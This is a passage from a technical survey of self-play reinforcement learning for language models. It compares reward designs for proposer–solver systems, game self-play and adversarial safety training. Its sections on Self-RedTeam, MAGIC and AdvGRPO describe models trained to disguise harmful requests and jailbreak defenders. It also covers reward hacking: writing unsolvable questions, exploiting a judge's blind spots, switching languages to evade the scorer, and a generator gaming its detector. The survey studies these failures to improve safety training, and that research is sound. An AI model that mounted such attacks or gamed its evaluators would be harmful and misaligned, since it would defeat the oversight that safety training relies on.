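| 5 of 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In R-Zero, at least one of the solver's five answers always matches the pseudo-label, because the pseudo-label is itself one of those answers. If only one matches, all five answers were different.

There is a good reason to favour questions of middling difficulty. Under GRPO, if every answer to a question earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the solver learns nothing. Suppose the solver answers a question eight times and each answer has probability $p$ of being correct. The chance of getting at least one right answer and at least one wrong one is

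$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8.$$

This is 99% when $p$ is 0.5, 57% when it is 0.1, and 15% when it is 0.02.

Absolute Zero and Dr. Zero seem to favour much harder questions than R-Zero, since both pay most when exactly one answer matches. Their difficulty rewards differ only by a constant factor of 5/4. But the proposer chooses the question, not the number of matches, which depends partly on luck. With five attempts, the average reward under Absolute Zero's formula is

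$$\mathbb{E}[r] = (1-p) - (1-p)^5.$$

The first term is the solver's failure rate, and the second removes the reward when all five attempts fail. The average reward is highest when $p$ is about 0.33, meaning the solver gets the question right about a third of the time. With eight attempts, the peak moves to about 0.26, so sampling more answers pushes the proposer towards harder questions even though the formula is the same.

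Giving no reward when every attempt fails also discourages questions with no correct answer or a wrong answer key. Dr. Zero needs this safeguard because the proposer, itself a model, writes the answer key. If the proposer's answer is wrong, the solver's five attempts will usually all fail to match it. But if one of them makes the same mistake, the proposer receives the maximum reward. Yue and colleagues also instruct the proposer to support every step with a retrieved passage, and they acknowledge that these measures reduce but do not eliminate wrong and ambiguous answers.

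Measuring a question's difficulty takes a lot of computation when every attempt to answer it involves several searches. Standard GRPO would generate four candidate questions from each prompt and four answers to each question, for a total of 20 runs. Yue and colleagues generate one question and five answers, for a total of six runs, and compare the question's reward with those of other questions that require the same number of search steps.

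With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Dr. Zero averaged 32.6% accuracy on seven question-answering benchmarks, compared with 32.7% for Search-R1, a method that trains on questions and answers written by people. The untrained model scored 13.4% with simple prompting and 27.0% with basic retrieval. Dr. Zero beat Search-R1 on all three benchmarks of simple factual questions but trailed it on all four that require combining several facts. With the 7-billion-parameter version of the model, Dr. Zero averaged 37.2% and Search-R1 averaged 38.4%.

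### Multi-Agent Evolve and the unsolvable question

Multi-Agent Evolve's difficulty reward is the only one in the table that is positive when every attempt at a question fails, and it is then at its maximum. If difficulty were all that counted, the proposer would score highest by writing unsolvable questions. Chen and colleagues recognise this danger and rely on the judge to prevent it.

One model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, acts as proposer, solver and judge, and all three roles update the same weights. Their rewards are

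$$R_{\text{proposer}} = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(\text{quality} + \text{difficulty} + \text{format}\right),$$

$$R_{\text{solver}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{judge's score} + \text{format}\right), \qquad R_{\text{judge}} = \text{format}.$$

The format reward is 1 if the output contains exactly one properly labelled question, answer or score, 0.5 if it contains more than one, and 0 otherwise. As in CoMAS, the judge is therefore not rewarded for accuracy, but it has more influence here because it scores questions as well as answers. Its instructions set a scale from 1 to 10. Answers with any factual, logical or calculation error should get 3 or less, as should questions that are unsolvable or self-contradictory. Ambiguous questions should get between 4 and 7, and clear, well-formed ones 8 or more. Questions with a quality score below 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 1, do not enter the solver's training pool.

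Suppose the proposer writes a question that contradicts itself. The judge gives it 0.2 for quality and gives each of the solver's answers 0.2 as well. The difficulty reward is then 0.8, and with correct formatting the proposer receives a total reward of 0.67. For a clear question with a quality score of 0.9, the proposer would receive 0.67 if the answers averaged 0.9, 0.80 if they averaged 0.5, and 0.90 if they averaged 0.2. Because of the quality score, the contradictory question brings no more reward than an easy one, and less than a hard question that makes sense. The filter also keeps the contradictory question from the solver, although the proposer still receives its 0.67.

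Both safeguards depend on the judge detecting the contradiction. If it gives the same question 0.9 for quality, the proposer's reward is 0.90 and the question enters the pool. The proposer and judge share the same weights, so the judge may well miss the flaws that the proposer missed.

Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Meets Skill Evolution*, argue that a reward of one minus accuracy rewards unsolvable questions too highly and destabilises training. For their search agents, they instead use $4p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the solver's success rate, and penalise the proposer if all attempts succeed or all fail. This removes the incentive to write unsolvable questions, but it requires a target answer for each question, which Multi-Agent Evolve does not need.

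Chen and colleagues compared four training settings. In the "zero" setting, the pool began with 16 questions written by the model. In the other three, it began with 967 questions from public training sets, without their answers. In those three settings, the proposer either wrote every new question from scratch ("no reference"), modelled every one on an existing question ("with reference"), or did each half the time ("half reference"). The table gives average accuracy over 22 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, reasoning and general knowledge.

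| Training | Average (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 55.33 |
| Absolute Zero, 100 steps | 57.72 |
| Multi-Agent Evolve, zero | 58.51 |
| Supervised training on the 967 questions with answers | 53.87 |
| Multi-Agent Evolve, with reference | 57.11 |
| Multi-Agent Evolve, no reference | 58.18 |
| Multi-Agent Evolve, half reference | 59.87 |

The best setting gained 4.5 points. Supervised training is a weak baseline because it made the model worse, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the small, wide-ranging question set. The lead over Absolute Zero in the zero setting is 0.8 points, and the results have no error ranges, so the lead may not be meaningful.

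The gains were also uneven. In the zero setting, accuracy on the MATH benchmark rose from 60.4% to 68.2%, and the score on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, rose from 78.2% to 92.3%. The SQuAD gain accounts for a fifth of the improvement in the overall average. The half-reference setting had the best average but lowered accuracy on AMC, a set of competition problems, from 39.8% to 35.5%.

Chen and colleagues removed parts of the half-reference setting and found that the quality filter mattered most. Without it, the overall average fell to 56.2%, and the average on benchmarks unrelated to the starting questions fell from 44.0% to 33.1%. This suggests that bad questions are a serious problem and that the judge catches many of them.

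The average fell to 57.8% when the solver's training was switched off, 57.9% when the proposer's was and 57.2% when the judge's was. The model still gained about 2.5 points with no reward for solving problems. The largest loss came from switching off the judge's training, which teaches it only to format its scores. Because the roles share weights, training one changes the others, and some of the gain may come from better formatting or closer attention to instructions.

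### Training the judge's standards

A judge that learns only formatting may not keep up with an improving solver. *J-Zero*, from August 2026, also trains the judge to tell better answers from worse ones. Training the judge on its own scores would reinforce its mistakes, so the method uses pairs of answers and infers which is better from how the agents produced them.

In one kind of pair of answers, the solver and the proposer answer the same task, and the solver's answer counts as better because only the solver has trained to answer. In the other kind, both answers come from the solver. One is its attempt at the whole task. For the other, the proposer divides the task into parts, the solver answers each part, and the proposer combines the results. The combined answer counts as better.

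These assumptions are only partly correct. Claude Opus 4.8, an outside judge, preferred the solver's answer to the proposer's in 87.9% of pairs at first and in about 66% later. It preferred the combined answer in only 21.1% of pairs in the first round, so most of those labels were wrong. That figure passed 50% in the fourth round and later reached 70–80%, after the solver could solve the parts well enough for the division to help.

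The proposer's reward is one minus the judge's mean score, minus a penalty for repetition, so it can still be rewarded for impossible tasks. But the system then trains the solver only on the tasks where the judge's scores vary most, which tends to exclude tasks where every answer is equally bad.

The experiments cover verifiable tasks, such as mathematics, and open-ended ones, such as creative writing. With Qwen3-4B-Base, the average score on verifiable tasks rose from 44.9 to 54.4, compared with 49.6 for R-Zero. On open-ended tasks it rose from 9.6 to 20.8, compared with 12.7 for R-Zero. Performance kept improving through ten rounds, whereas R-Zero peaked after two.

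With the judge frozen, the model still made most of these gains, scoring 52.7 on verifiable tasks and 16.4 on open-ended ones. The judge was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, an existing reward model twice the size of the solver. J-Zero needs no interpreter, vote or answer key, but it starts with a judge that another project had already trained. R-Zero doesn't use one, so the comparison between them also measures the value of a good reward model.

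### Drawing problems from documents

A proposer without outside sources can write questions only from information already in its weights, and a solver that shares those weights or started from the same model has much the same information. To address this, *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives the proposer documents that the solver can't see. One model plays both roles. As proposer, it reads a passage from a collection of 20,000 documents, writes a question and extracts the answer from the text. As solver, it sees only the question and makes eight attempts, and a program compares each one with the extracted answer.

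The proposer's reward depends on the variance of the results, which is $p(1-p)$ for a success rate $p$:

$$r = \exp\left(-\frac{(p(1-p) - 0.25)^2}{0.02}\right).$$

The reward is 1 if four of the eight attempts succeed, 0.82 if two do, 0.37 if one does and 0.04 if none do. An invalid question incurs a penalty of 0.1.

Across mathematics and general reasoning benchmarks, SPICE improved Qwen3-4B-Base from 35.8% to 44.9% and Qwen3-8B-Base from 43.0% to 48.7%. The 3- and 8-billion-parameter OctoThinker models gained 10.5 and 11.9 points. SPICE outperformed both R-Zero and Absolute Zero on all four models.

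Liu and colleagues also tested whether the two roles were improving together. The success rate of a solver fixed at training step 200 fell from 55% to 35% as it faced questions from later versions of the proposer. When they fixed the proposer at step 200 instead, later solvers raised the success rate from 55% to 85%. The questions had become harder and the solver had become better, and a single success rate could not have shown both changes.

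Because the model works from documents, it doesn't have to supply both the question and the answer from memory. The documents have to come from outside, but nobody has to write questions about them. The model also has to read them correctly, since no external check confirms that the extracted answer follows from the passage.

### Building environments and exploring them

Questions with a single answer are poor practice for tasks that take many steps, such as operating software. In *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the proposer instead writes environments, which are Python programs that present a situation, respond to each action and award points. The same model then learns by acting in them. A simple example is a guessing game that gives feedback after every guess.

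For each environment, the proposer also writes a hint that should help without revealing the answer. Part of the proposer's reward comes from comparing the solver's results with and without the hint:

$$\text{regret} = \text{average reward with the hint} - \text{average reward without it}.$$

In one environment about audio, the solver averaged 0.30 without the hint and 0.65 with it, for a regret of 0.35. Regret is near zero if the task is so easy that the solver doesn't need the hint or so hard that the hint doesn't help, so this term gives no reward for an impossible environment. It gives the most reward for a task that the solver never completes alone but always completes with the hint, whereas Absolute Zero's formula would give that task no reward.

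In the final design, regret makes up 40% of the proposer's reward. The other 60% is a more conventional difficulty reward, which is highest when the solver succeeds between 40% and 60% of the time. The regret estimate was often negative for the two smaller models, whose hints sometimes misled them, so much of their proposers' training signal may have come from the difficulty reward.

Liu and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on generated games and tested them on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science, coding and reasoning. Their strongest baseline was RLVE, a set of 400 hand-engineered environments.

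| Model | Untrained | RLVE | SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 38.9 | 42.5 | 44.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.8 | 53.8 | 55.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 50.2 | 53.0 | 58.3 |

Like SPICE, SPADE gives the proposer documents, here 15,000 texts on mathematics and science. It also gives the proposer a memory of earlier environments that produced high regret. The largest model's average fell to 53.5 without the documents and to 53.2 without the memory. At one point in the run without documents, the proposer wrote the same rotating-maze task 41 times in a row. Training on a fixed set of environments written by the much stronger GPT-5.5 gave an average of 53.0. All of these figures are probably somewhat too high, because each run's best checkpoint was chosen on the same eight benchmarks used to calculate the averages.

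SPADE does not need people to build environments, but its scoring is less reliable than Absolute Zero's. In Absolute Zero, the output the interpreter produces for a program is the correct answer by definition. In SPADE, the model also writes the code that decides whether the solver has succeeded, and that code can run without errors yet reward something other than what the instructions ask for. SPADE checks that each program runs, and for tool-use environments, a language model also checks that the goals are achievable.

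*Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) avoids model-written scoring by using existing environments. The proposer explores an environment, decides on a task and carries it out. The system saves the environment's final state, along with states that the proposer marks as completed subtasks. The solver then starts where the proposer started, with only a description of the task. It earns a reward of 1 if it reaches the same final state, and otherwise earns the fraction of subtasks it completed.

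The proposer has already reached the final state, so the goal is achievable, although a vague description can still leave the solver unable to tell which state to aim for. Subtask rewards also let the solver learn from groups in which every attempt fails, because attempts that complete different numbers of subtasks earn different rewards. By the end of training in AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps, 22% of attempts earned no reward, compared with 39% without subtask rewards.

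The proposer's difficulty reward uses R-Zero's formula, with small additions for subtasks and varied actions. The success rate here is the share of attempts that reach the saved state, whereas R-Zero uses the share that agree with one another. The table compares success rates on household tasks (ALFWorld) and simulated science experiments (ScienceWorld), both with Qwen3-4B, and on AppWorld with Qwen3-30B-A3B. In Self-Challenging, an untrained proposer writes both the tasks and the programs that check them.

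| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1 | 7.0 | 25.2 |
| R-Zero, voting on the final state | 24.3 | 24.8 | 47.3 |
| Self-Challenging | 66.4 | 35.7 | 51.9 |
| Explorer-Zero | 85.1 | 42.9 | 59.7 |
| Human-written tasks | 95.7 | 49.6 | 62.7 |
| Explorer-Zero, then human-written tasks | 98.6 | 63.3 | 69.2 |

Exploration and subtasks both improved results on ScienceWorld. A version whose proposer wrote tasks without exploring and whose solver was scored by the most common final state reached only 4.8%. Exploration raised this to 24.7%, and subtasks raised it to 42.9%.

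Explorer-Zero trains without human-written tasks or success checks, but it still needs a human-built environment that a program can reset and compare with a saved state. Human-written tasks were still better for training wherever they were available. Training on them after Explorer-Zero gave the best results, but the combined training included 200 additional steps of self-play, so some of its advantage may come from training for longer.

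## Rewards from winning games and from attacking or defending a model

A game's fixed rules can replace the scoring code that SPADE's model writes for itself. Liu and colleagues name SPIRAL, an earlier system built on simple games, as one of SPADE's closest predecessors.

### One model in both seats

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had a single model play both sides of three two-player games: tic-tac-toe, in which both players see the whole board; Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards, one for each player and one left over; and Simple Negotiation, in which players who value five goods differently make each other offers. At each turn, the model reads the state of the game, reasons in text and states a move. The winner receives 1 and the loser −1, or both receive 0 for a draw, and each player's result applies to every turn that player took.

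A player's seat affects its chances. By the end of training, the player who moved first won 62.4% of games, which gives that seat an average reward of about +0.25 and the other about −0.25. A single baseline for both seats cannot correct for this, because the two rewards in every game add up to zero and the baseline would stay at zero too. SPIRAL therefore keeps a running average $b_{G,p}$ for each game $G$ and player position $p$, and subtracts it from that player's reward $R_p$:

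$$b_{G,p} \leftarrow 0.95\,b_{G,p} + 0.05\,R_p, \qquad A_{G,p} = R_p - b_{G,p}.$$

With averages of ±0.25, a win from the first seat has an advantage of 0.75 and a win from the second has 1.25.

Training broke down without these separate baselines. Between steps 100 and 200, the model stopped writing out its reasoning and gave only a move, such as "bet". Its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%. A baseline does not change the average update, so noise is the likely cause. The size of the updates jumped erratically and then fell almost to zero, which fits that explanation.

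With the baselines in place, training on the games improved scores on unrelated subjects. Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model without instruction tuning, averaged 34.0% on eight benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge before training, and 44.5% after 400 steps. The table compares this result with those from other ways of training the same model.

| Training | Average (%) |
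|---|---|
| None | 34.0 |
| Kuhn poker against Mistral-Small-3 | 29.6 |
| Kuhn poker against Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite | 33.4 |
| Imitating 25,000 winning games by Qwen3-32B | 39.7 |
| Self-play, Simple Negotiation | 40.0 |
| Self-play, tic-tac-toe | 41.3 |
| Self-play, Kuhn poker | 43.4 |
| Self-play, tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker | 41.3 |
| Self-play, all three games | 44.5 |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with known answers | 46.0 |
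| The same, followed by self-play | 47.9 |

Self-play's lead over imitation is unlikely to be luck. Over three random seeds, self-play averaged 44.5 with a spread of 0.5, and imitation averaged 39.6 with a spread of 0.4. The evidence for mixing games is weaker, since adding tic-tac-toe to Kuhn poker lowered the average by two points.

When the model trained against a fixed opponent, Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, its win rate rose from zero at step 16 to 62.5% at step 384, but its benchmark average ended slightly below its starting point. In self-play the opponent improves along with the player, and the model's win rate against its own version from 16 steps earlier stayed between 50% and 53%. Liu and colleagues also tried an opponent that moved at random, and performance collapsed. This tests whether almost any reward would work, since arbitrary rewards can strengthen useful habits that a model already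 has.

### Strategy or practice at reasoning

Liu and colleagues attribute the transfer to reasoning habits that the games reward. They had GPT-4.1 label 290 Kuhn poker games and 46,792 mathematics solutions by the kinds of reasoning they contained. Late in training, the model worked through cases one by one in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. It explicitly calculated expected value in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions. These figures are compatible with transfer, but they come only from SPIRAL's checkpoints, and a model trained on mathematics alone might work through cases just as often.

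Longer reasoning does not explain the gain, since the trained model produced about half as many reasoning tokens per turn as the untrained model, which averaged 4,061. The untrained model's games lasted only 1.7 moves on average, and a complete game of tic-tac-toe takes at least five, so many games probably ended with an unusable move. The model may have learned, in part, to finish its reasoning and state an answer in the required form, which would help on any benchmark.

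Results for other models support this reading. Three base models gained between 8.0 and 10.5 points. Three models that had already had instruction tuning or reasoning training gained much less: 2.0 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 1.8 for Qwen3-4B-Instruct and 1.4 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to reason. In the games themselves, SPIRAL raised the win rate against Gemini-2.0-Flash from 18.7% to 59.5% across six games, three of them new to the model, but an instruction-tuned model with no game training reached 57.6%.

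Learning the format cannot explain the whole gain, though. A model that beats Gemini in most of its games has also learned to finish its turns, yet its benchmark average did not rise. Imitation also teaches format, but it gave only 5.7 of the 10.5 points, and doubling the examples to imitate added nothing.

The games themselves provide better evidence than the benchmarks that SPIRAL's model learned some strategy. On larger, unseen versions of the three games, it won 36.1% on average, against 18.4% for the imitator and 11.0% for the untrained model. A more informative control for the benchmarks would be training on single-player puzzles with the same format, number of turns and reward, which would keep the practice at reasoning but remove the opponent.

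### Games with a partner

*MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) added cooperation. It trained Qwen3-4B, which already reasons at length, on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a small version of Hanabi, a card game in which partners cannot see their own cards and rely on each other's hints. In Hanabi, both players receive a reward of 1 for each card either of them plays correctly, up to a total of 4. MARSHAL credits each turn with the rewards that come after it, then subtracts the average for that player's role.

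The table gives the model's average scores on seven mathematics and question-answering benchmarks when it worked alone, in a debate with an affirmative and a negative side, or in AutoGen.

| Arrangement | Untrained | SPIRAL | MARSHAL, all three games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 60.7 | 63.8 | 62.8 |
| Debate | 72.5 | 73.4 | 76.0 |
| AutoGen | 79.1 | 80.1 | 82.2 |

Scores are comparable only within a row. On AQUA, a multiple-choice set, the untrained model scores 39.8% alone and 80.7% in debate. The difference probably reflects how each test collected answers more than the value of debating.

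MARSHAL's model gained less than SPIRAL's when it worked alone and more when it worked with others, so it may have learned something about dealing with a partner. An analysis of its failed debates on graduate-level science questions is consistent with this. Failures in which an agent ignored its partner or drifted off the task fell by 11.5%, compared with about 7% for formatting errors, repetition and similar problems. MARSHAL's reward also includes a small bonus for shorter replies, so practice at long reasoning is an unlikely explanation.

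Yuan and colleagues conclude that competitive games build skill for debate and cooperative games build skill for cooperation. The debate results fit this conclusion. Models trained only on tic-tac-toe or Kuhn poker, which are competitive, scored 75.0% and 74.5%, while a model trained only on Hanabi, which is cooperative, scored 73.7%. In AutoGen, the cooperative setting, however, the Kuhn poker and Hanabi models tied at 81.5%. The largest single gain, ten points on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, amounts to three questions out of 30.

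Training against fixed opponents again produced skills that transferred poorly to other games. A model trained on tic-tac-toe against a fixed expert scored 88.0 at that game when it moved first, compared with 75.3 for its self-play counterpart, but only 20.4 at the related game Connect Four, compared with 30.7. The model trained the same way on Kuhn poker scored zero on all five other games, possibly because it had lost the ability to make legal moves in them.

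MARSHAL performed worse without separate averages for each role, but it was still effective. The loss was small for the Hanabi model, whose score on its own game fell from 55.6 to 52.5. Both Hanabi players receive similar rewards, so a shared average works almost as well.

### Safety as a contest

The scores in these games don't measure safety, and training without a safety reward can weaken a model's refusals. But a game can also be about safety, with an attacker that rewrites a request to draw out a harmful reply, a defender that answers it, and a judge that decides who won.

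*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes Self-RedTeam, in which a single model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker receives a seed request that is harmful half the time and harmless otherwise. It disguises harmful requests and makes harmless ones look suspicious. Each role reasons privately and shows its opponent only the result. A fixed classifier, WildGuard-7B, then checks whether the prompt was harmful, whether the reply was harmful and whether it was a refusal.

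The defender's reward has one term for harm and another for appropriate refusal, and the attacker receives the negative of both. If each term is worth 1, the outcomes are as follows.

| Prompt | Reply | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refuses | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Says something harmless without refusing | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Complies harmfully | −2 | +2 |
| Harmless | Answers harmlessly | +2 | −2 |
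| Harmless | Refuses | 0 | 0 |

A defender that refuses everything therefore loses reward on half the prompts. Unfortunately, the second row shows that a reply that steers a dangerous question toward safe information scores worse than a flat refusal.

The attacker earns an extra reward if its prompt matches the seed in being harmful or harmless, and both roles earn one for correct formatting. Training standardises advantages separately for each role, as in SPIRAL. A second training signal teaches the model to imitate its own earlier replies to ordinary requests, which protects its conversational ability.

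Liu and colleagues support the design with a proof about Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. The proof scores a refusal as zero, and the defender can always refuse, so its average score at equilibrium is at least zero. No prompt can draw replies with a negative average score at equilibrium, because the attacker would gain by switching to that prompt. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter equilibrium, in which the defender gives the best available reply to every possible prompt, and extends the guarantee from the average to each individual reply. Both proofs define safety by the judge's score and apply only at equilibrium. Real training at best approaches that state, and opponents can cycle through strategies without getting closer to it.

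MAGIC gives the attacker and the defender separate weights. Wen and colleagues argue that opposite goals pull shared weights in conflicting directions. An untrained attacker often refused to rewrite harmful requests, so they first trained it on worked examples of 20 rewriting strategies. They then trained the two models in turn, keeping one fixed while updating the other. MAGIC's rewards resemble Self-RedTeam's, and it uses Qwen3Guard as the judge.

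The AdvGRPO system in *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also alternates between two models, an attacker and a defender. GPT-4.1 scores each output from 0 to 1. The attacker gets a higher reward the more fully the defender's reply serves the harmful request, and it is also rewarded for a coherent prompt that stays faithful to that request. The defender's reward is a helpfulness score on harmless requests and one minus the attack score on harmful ones.

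If one score ranges from 0 to 1 within a group of outputs and another only from 0.80 to 0.90, differences in their sum come mostly from the first. AdvGRPO avoids this by putting the scores on a common scale within each group before adding them.

The attacker also has a head start, because the defender dominated when both models began untrained. Deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones, so the defender's rewards were nearly uniform and it learned little from them. Removing a model's safety training did not make it a good attacker. Against GPT-4.1, models without their safety training drew harmful replies to 12% to 55% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard test set. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained as an attacker, with up to five turns per attempt, reached 91%, up from 60% before training. It also succeeded on 82% to 89% of the requests against three models it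 had never trained against.

### Attack success and helpfulness

All three projects trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a defender. In the next table, the WildJailbreak and DAN columns give the percentage of disguised harmful prompts that got a harmful reply, before and after training. The last two columns give the percentage of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts that the model answered.

| System | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildJailbreak, harmless | XSTest, harmless |
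|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | 86.4 → 48.9 | 39.0 → 22.2 | 99.2 → 97.9 | 94.8 → 96.0 |
| MAGIC | 70.1 → 19.8 | 32.7 → 4.3 | 99.2 → 96.8 | 94.0 → 94.5 |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 85.9 → 31.7 | 39.3 → 25.7 | 99.2 → 95.6 | 95.6 → 95.6 |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 85.9 → 21.2 | 39.3 → 24.0 | 99.2 → 88.8 | 95.6 → 93.6 |

The projects started from the same model, but their starting figures differ because they used different judges and test settings, so each row is best compared with its own starting point. Attack success fell sharply in every project, with only a small loss of helpfulness in most. In AdvGRPO, a stronger attacker produced a more robust defender, but that defender also refused more harmless requests.

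The side effects depend on the model. MAGIC cut attack success on WildJailbreak from 58.3% to 7.6% for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. But that model's score on AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge compares everyday replies with those of a stronger model, fell from 38.1% to 31.0%. Llama-3.1-8B's score barely changed. With Self-RedTeam, the Qwen model's score rose slightly, while Llama's fell from 24.7% to 21.4%.

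Self-RedTeam's imitation signal accounts for much of that preserved quality. Without it, the 14-billion-parameter model's AlpacaEval score fell from 36.9% to 21.0%. Adding the signal brought the score to 38.1% but raised attack success on WildJailbreak from 27.2% to 37.2%. Removing the private reasoning, and the imitation signal with it, gave a better balance than the full method, with 37.7% on AlpacaEval and 30.8% attack success. The same change failed on Llama-3.1-8B, which then answered only 52.8% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts.

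Multi-turn attacks still often succeed against models trained to resist them. X-Teaming, an automated method that plans attacks over several turns and tries up to ten strategies for each request, succeeded on 94.9% of requests against the 7-billion-parameter model before MAGIC training and 85.4% after. In Self-RedTeam's tests, training lowered X-Teaming's success rate against the 14-billion-parameter model from 76% to 66%.

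Attackers can also train against a whole team of agents, as in AdvEvo-MARL, which Zong and colleagues describe in their survey. The agents learn to resist attacks while doing their ordinary work, so that the team does not depend on a separate guard.

### What a moving opponent adds

In Self-RedTeam, self-play protected the model better than training on a fixed collection of attacks. When both methods included imitation, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against the 14-billion-parameter model 37.2% of the time after self-play and 50.5% of the time after training on fixed attacks. Self-play without imitation took 44% to 48% longer than training on fixed attacks because the model had to generate the attacks.

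MAGIC's comparisons lead to a different conclusion. The figures below are for the 7-billion-parameter model, and both WildJailbreak columns are percentages.

| Training | Attack success | Harmless prompts answered | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1 | 99.2 | 33.7 |
| Plain harmful requests, no attacker | 12.7 | 49.6 | 34.5 |
| Frozen attacker | 12.7 | 91.6 | 23.5 |
| Attacker without prior training | 8.0 | 87.6 | 28.2 |
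| Full MAGIC | 19.8 | 96.8 | 33.2 |

Every simpler version resisted these attacks better than the full contest, but the full contest produced a more helpful defender. A defender trained only on plain harmful requests refused half of the harmless prompts that looked like attacks, while one trained against a capable, changing attacker more often distinguished such prompts from real attacks. In Self-RedTeam, by contrast, training against a changing attacker improved safety but slightly reduced compliance with harmless prompts, from 98.8% to 96.9%.

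It remains unclear whether the attacker and defender should share one set of weights or have separate ones. MAGIC outperformed Self-RedTeam on nearly every safety measure in Wen and colleagues' tests, but it also used a different judge and algorithm and prepared its attacker in advance, and any of these differences could explain the result.

AdvGRPO's tests of its components are suggestive at best. Over three seeds, attack success on WildJailbreak averaged 21.8% for the full method (standard deviation 5 points), 30.4% without the separate scaling of scores (15 points) and 32.1% without the attacker's head start (17 points). With this much variation, three runs cannot establish that either component helps, though the full method's results were more consistent.

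### A critic that gains when its partner improves

WaltzRL replaces the attacker with a critic that advises a conversation agent. According to Zong and colleagues' summary, the two train together, and the critic earns a reward only when its suggestions improve the agent's next reply. ECHO used the same principle for shopping and search tasks.

A critic's incentives differ usefully from those of an attacker in a contest. The attacker gains when the defender causes harm or refuses needlessly, while the critic gains by repairing either mistake, provided that the score counts both. As in ECHO, the critic earns nothing for objecting to a reply that was already good. The conversation agent also needs a reward for the quality of its replies, because if it were rewarded only for improving, it could gain by starting with a bad reply.

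However, a critic works only on the prompts that developers supply, so it cannot expose a weakness that none of those prompts triggers. Developers could combine the two approaches, using an attacker to find difficult prompts and a critic to help the defender answer them.

### Attackers that settle on one trick

An attacker is rewarded for any attack that works, so the reward doesn't encourage it to try other tactics once one succeeds. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used a single tactic, even though its seed requests varied widely. In Self-RedTeam, no tactic exceeded 30%, and the effective number of tactics, which gives rare tactics little weight, was 4.6, compared with 1.9 for the attacker trained against a fixed defender.

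An adapting defender only partly explains the variety of attacks. It can learn to refuse the attacker's favourite tactic, which makes that tactic worthless. But self-play without private reasoning produced the least varied attacks, even though its defender was adapting too. AdvGRPO's attacker also narrowed to a few ways of framing a request, despite facing a defender that changed.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two remedies that keep the attacker's word choice unpredictable. A bonus for unpredictability increased variety slightly but was hard to tune. The other remedy kept the wording varied but left the dominant tactic in place, since an attacker can word the same tactic in many ways. The researchers suggest rewarding approaches that differ from earlier ones, giving the attacker several different instructions, and adding attacks from outside sources. The narrow range of attacks may explain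 why their defenders still gave harmful replies to about a quarter of the DAN prompts, which people had written in a different style.

Zong and colleagues describe three other projects that change what the attacker or defender faces. The first disables attacks once the attacker has found them, the second trains the defender against a population of different attackers, and the third replays earlier failures so that the defender does not forget them.

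### Reliance on the judge

If the judge has a blind spot, the defender can learn to give unsafe replies that the judge rates as safe, and the attacker can learn to make attacks that the judge wrongly counts as successful. Because switching languages might evade the scorer, Bullwinkel and colleagues gave the defender no reward if more than 30% of the letters in its reply to an English request came from a non-Latin alphabet.

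Liu and colleagues give several reasons to think that Self-RedTeam's gains are not just a product of its judge. When tested with WildGuard, a version trained with Qwen3Guard beat the version trained with WildGuard on 8 of 11 measures, which would be surprising if the latter had merely learned WildGuard's weaknesses. Attack success also fell in the automated attack tests, which were judged by other models. They add that four of the benchmarks come with their own labels, but this is weaker evidence because those labels establish which prompts are harmful, and a test still needs a way to judge the replies.

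MAGIC's results give more cause for concern because Qwen3Guard was both the training judge and the main test judge. With Qwen3Guard as the judge, training cut the 7-billion-parameter model's rate of harmful replies to HarmBench's plain requests from 25.0% to 1.9%. In a separate test with GPT-4o as the judge, training roughly halved the rate on unmodified requests, from 25.6% to 13.4%, which is a real improvement but a much smaller one. The two judges' rates were close before training but differed by a factor of seven afterwards. Self-RedTeam's model, which was trained with WildGuard, showed a similar gap, with rates of 4.7% under Qwen3Guard and 19.4% under GPT-4o. The cause may therefore be a weakness that safety classifiers share, or a difference between the two test set-ups, rather than something peculiar to Qwen3Guard.

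One response is to train the judge as well. TriPlay-RL, also in Zong and colleagues' survey, trains an attacker, a defender and an evaluator together. *Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related contest that shows how difficult this can be. A generator learns to make claims that a source document does not support, and a detector learns to catch them. The generator's basic reward follows Absolute Zero's formula, so it earns the most for claims that the detector rarely catches.

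The generator began to write true answers. The detector correctly let most of them pass, so the generator earned a high reward, and the true answers entered the detector's training data labeled "hallucinated". Yang and colleagues then required a claim either to omit the known correct answer or to name something absent from the question and the source. The generator began to produce refusals and empty replies, which also omit the correct answer, so they had to add a penalty of −1 to prevent this.

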